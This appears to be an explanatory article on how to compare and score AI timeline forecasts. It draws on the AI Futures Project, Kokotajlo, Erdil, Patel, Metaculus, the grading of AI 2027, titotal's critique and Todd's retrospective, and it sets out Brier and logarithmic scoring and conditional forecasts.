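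Some claims are too vague to compare with others. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the nine predictions in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". The report does not define AGI, so nobody can say whether this claim is bolder than Patel's.

### Four claims from late 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, Patel's from the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), and Erdil's from the debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast.

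| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | Slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Assumes no substantial one |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not specified |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Not specified |
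| Metaculus users | Before November 2026 | AI that passes a set of tests | Median of November 2030 | Allows for them |

**The AI Futures Project and Patel** are forecasting nearly the same milestone, and they may hardly disagree. Patel says "by 2030" without giving a probability, and adds that the milestone could plausibly come in 2027. A forecaster who gave TED-AI a 45% chance before 2028 and an 80% chance before 2030 could have made both statements.

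Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree. Erdil may mean something stricter by "full automation" than AI that outperforms experts, since the phrase could include physical work. But they also gave different chances of an imminent intelligence explosion, around 20% and above 50% in Patel's summary. Those are odds of about one to four and better than one to one, which differ by a factor of at least four.

Even this comparison is inexact, because Patel's summary covers the period before 2029, while Erdil's estimate in the recording was 10% to 20% for the next three years, which end almost a year later. If the chance is spread evenly over those three years, 20% becomes about 14% before 2029.

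Metaculus users answered a different question. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, the AI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. The AI must also have a robot assemble a model car. An AI could outperform experts at all desk work but fail the robot test. It could also pass every test without being a good scientist.

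The crowd's forecast also allows for slowdowns. If users expected delays like those the Swift Centre panel later forecast, their median without a slowdown would be early 2030. They also answered before METR reported on Anthropic's progress, so the fairest comparison is with the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. Lifland, the group's most cautious forecaster, then had a median of January 2030 for an automated coder (AC), a lower bar than TED-AI. His views and the crowd's may therefore not have been far apart.

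### What the remaining disagreement is about

Once the claims match, two forecasters can still disagree about inputs, about how much progress those inputs yield, and about how people will react to AI. One way to separate these disagreements is to replace one forecaster's assumptions with the other's, one at a time.

In a hypothetical example, Ana thinks AGI needs six more doublings of research compute and expects two a year. Ben thinks it needs twelve, expects one a year, and also expects governments to impose a one-year delay.

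| Doublings needed | Doublings per year | Delay | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Ana) | 2 (Ana) | None (Ana) | 3 years |
| 6 (Ana) | 1 (Ben) | None (Ana) | 6 years |
| 12 (Ben) | 2 (Ana) | None (Ana) | 6 years |
| 12 (Ben) | 1 (Ben) | None (Ana) | 12 years |
| 12 (Ben) | 1 (Ben) | 1 year (Ben) | 13 years |

The two forecasts differ by ten years. Only one of those years comes from their political assumptions, and the other nine come from their assumptions about how fast computing power will grow and how much of it AGI will need. Changing either technical assumption alone adds three years, but changing both adds nine. The extra three years can't be assigned to either assumption, because slower growth in computing power causes a longer delay when AGI needs more of it.

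Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about yield. Erdil said the crux is whether a software-only singularity would go far enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that it would. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably speed up greatly once AI does all AI research, and that AI's weaknesses, such as needing too much data, will then disappear fairly quickly. More information about spending plans would do little to settle this disagreement.

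Patel's forecast also depends on yield. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason that forecast changed. In 2024 the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts that help them understand, but AI companies mostly want training methods that measurably work, which persistent trial and error can find.

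Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions, but replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also argues that models like GPT-6 could not yet automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast therefore depends on automated AI research to supply the missing abilities. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the computing power needed to test ideas, since checking a proof takes little, while testing a training method can take a great many chips.

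Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, places the disagreement after the automation of AI research. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but people with long timelines often doubt that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would quickly lead to TED-AI. They expect that step to require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Someone who already held that view can accept all of the report's findings without changing their date for TED-AI.

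### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Comparing one forecaster's claims over time requires the same care. These are Kokotajlo's medians:

| Date of statement | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AC | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | TED-AI | 2030 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
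| August 2026 | SAR | Around the end of 2028 |
| Late 2026 | SAR | May 2027 |

The middle column shows that Kokotajlo's dates are for different milestones, so his forecast moved later in 2025 by more than the two years between them. An AC would come before an intelligence explosion, so a median of late 2029 for the AC implies a median at least that late for the explosion. His AC date then moved about two years earlier between the start of 2026 and August, back to roughly the date he first gave for the explosion.

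According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. The post suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

The later changes came from both measurements and judgement. The AI Futures Project attributed the April revision to METR's faster trend and to how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months.

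The spoken and written forecasts also differ. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research in 2027 "slightly more likely than not", which would put the median near the end of the year, not in May. He may have been allowing for a slowdown or speaking less precisely.

Forecasters should respond to new evidence, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. Revisions that always went in the same direction would be a fault, because a forecaster who can predict the next change should make it now. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, and in 2026 he moved it to an earlier one.

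### Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives

Nobody can fully score a forecast for 2040 yet, but forecasters also make predictions that come due sooner. A common measure for these is the *Brier score*:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in 2026, so his forecast scored 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

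A forecast that gives a probability for every year can be partly tested each year. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 while the second gives it 10%. If SAR does not arrive that year, the reader should then trust the second forecaster twice as much as the first, because the second gave a 90% chance to what happened and the first gave 45%. If SAR does arrive, the first should get about 85% of the reader's trust.

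Erdil and Kokotajlo made predictions for 2027 that will help readers compare their timelines. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If that happens in 2027 but superintelligence does not arrive, the outcome will support Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's.

Scoring predictions works only if the rules are clear in advance. Lee reports that Benaich's team grades its own predictions every year, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, the team requires all of them to be met, so it can't claim success by meeting only the easiest. This rule can't be applied to a forecast like "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check.

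### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to allow a different kind of score. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

For example, in the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the scenario's pace.

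Across all the measures, progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65) and come in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the projected arrival of superintelligence to mid-2030.

The average hides large differences:

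- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- AI's contribution to AI research was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

The result also depends on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%.

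By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. The figure had changed partly because the forecasters no longer graded older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. They also acknowledged that some predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI.

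In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was accelerating AI progress by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. That figure covers only one measure, which had been far behind in February, and it depends on METR's uncertain estimate for one company. It does not mean that progress overall had gone from 65% of the predicted pace to ahead of schedule.

### titotal's critique

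A forecast can do well on near-term predictions even if the model behind its final date is poor. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a detailed critique arguing that the model behind *AI 2027* had very little empirical support.

The main target was *superexponential growth*, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take only 50 months:

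5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, which would never happen with ordinary exponential growth. The choice of curve greatly affects the date, but it can barely be tested with early data because the two curves are only about six weeks apart after three doublings.

titotal also objected that the forecasters had used their own judgement, not the curve they had fitted, to predict when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks. The critique pointed out too that a graph they had shared online did not show a typical run of their model.

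Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted the graph was misleading, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding errors. But they defended adjusting a model by judgement when data are missing, and argued that publishing an imperfect model lets others criticise and improve it. Their revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, with a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. They had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, and said the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was above 10% even without it.

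Some readers were not satisfied. One complained that a model with so many adjustable settings mostly reflected its authors' intuitions, and that these were weaker evidence than a trend that would have produced the same date whoever extended it. Another saw the calculations as a check that the scenario was consistent with known trends, and thought nobody could derive an AGI date from a simple extrapolation anyway.

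The misleading graph also affected the later grading. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the graph's curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the model that matches the scenario's speed. Horizons grew quickly, as the forecasters had expected, but this does not confirm their superexponential curve, since an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time would have looked much the same.

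### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
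| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

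Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and so did Todd, whose forecasts were better than most. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and not by much. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect anything these leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

That rule may not work over longer periods, because Todd tested it only on much nearer events. If it did, a leader's prediction of AGI in two years would mean that AGI is two to six years away.

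AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse picture of prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few for a general conclusion, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones. It also gives a prediction that comes true a few months late the same score as one that never comes true, while Todd's rule treats lateness as a smaller error.

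Todd's results are more systematic, but they do not amount to many independent tests. AI capabilities improved faster after 2024 than before, so forecasters who expected a return to the old pace were wrong about several questions at once. If progress had slowed instead, the same superforecasters might have looked best. Despite the progress on benchmarks, AI has had little effect on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

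A 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gives a reason for caution about AGI dates in general. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed closely resembled those whose dates had not yet passed.

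Recent forecasts do not follow that pattern. In October 2025, Metaculus forecast AGI in eight years, and within a year it forecast AGI in about four. The expected wait fell by much more than the time that had passed, so these forecasters are responding to something besides the passage of time. They could still be overreacting, and we can't tell from older forecasts, because most earlier forecasters had no comparable measurements of AI progress.

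### When the assumed funding or policy doesn't happen

A forecast is harder to score when it fails because people made different decisions than the forecaster expected. The forecaster may say that the prediction about technology was right and only the assumption about funding was wrong. This can be a fair defence, and a scorer can check it by separately grading the assumptions about inputs, such as funding, and the predictions of what capability those inputs would produce.

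Suppose AI's time horizon is two hours. A forecaster expects research compute to quadruple every year and, on that basis, expects the horizon to reach 32 hours in 28 months. That is four doublings of seven months each. The forecaster also says that if computing power only doubles each year, the horizon will double half as often, which gives eight hours. When the 28 months are over, the scorer puts the actual growth of computing power into the forecaster's own formula and compares the answer with the actual horizon:

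| Actual growth of compute | Formula's answer | Actual horizon | Input path | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples yearly | 32 hours | 32 hours | Right | Right |
| Doubles yearly | 8 hours | 8 hours | Wrong | Right |
| Quadruples yearly | 32 hours | 8 hours | Right | Wrong |
| Doubles yearly | 8 hours | 32 hours | Wrong | Wrong |

In the second row, the headline forecast was wrong, but the forecaster understood the technology and their defence is justified. In the last row, the headline forecast of 32 hours was right only because two errors cancelled out. A scorer who looked only at the headline forecasts would misjudge both forecasters.

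Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was too slow because it underestimated how quickly research would improve algorithms. It assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the figure nearer 200%. Over five years, the lower rate produces a 3.7-fold gain and the higher rate a 243-fold gain. Better predictions of investment would not have fixed the forecast, since its assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly close to what happened.

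Blaming a wrong forecast on a condition that did not hold is an excuse when the forecaster chooses the condition afterwards. Something unexpected always happens, so anyone whose forecast was wrong can find an event to blame. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' predictions for about two decades and found that those who were wrong often argued that some necessary condition had not held, or that they had only been early.

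To prevent this, forecasters can publish both the condition and its probability before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of no slowdown and, if there is none, a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027. The chance of both is 48%. A *logarithmic score*, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, divides neatly between the two parts:

log(0.48) = log(0.80) + log(0.60)

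If there is no slowdown and SAR arrives, the political and technical predictions are scored separately, and the overall score is their sum. If a slowdown happens, the technical forecast gets no score because it was not tested. The forecaster can't count it as a success, and also loses points for giving the slowdown only a 20% chance.

The condition also has to be precise enough to check. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which states the condition in advance but does not define "substantial". Suppose 2027 ends without SAR, after several companies have paused training for a few weeks and California has capped research compute for part of the year. The forecasters could say their condition had failed, and critics could say the delays were too small to matter. A numerical threshold would settle the argument. For example, the condition could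 count as failed only if deliberate measures cut the leading company's research compute by half for at least three months.
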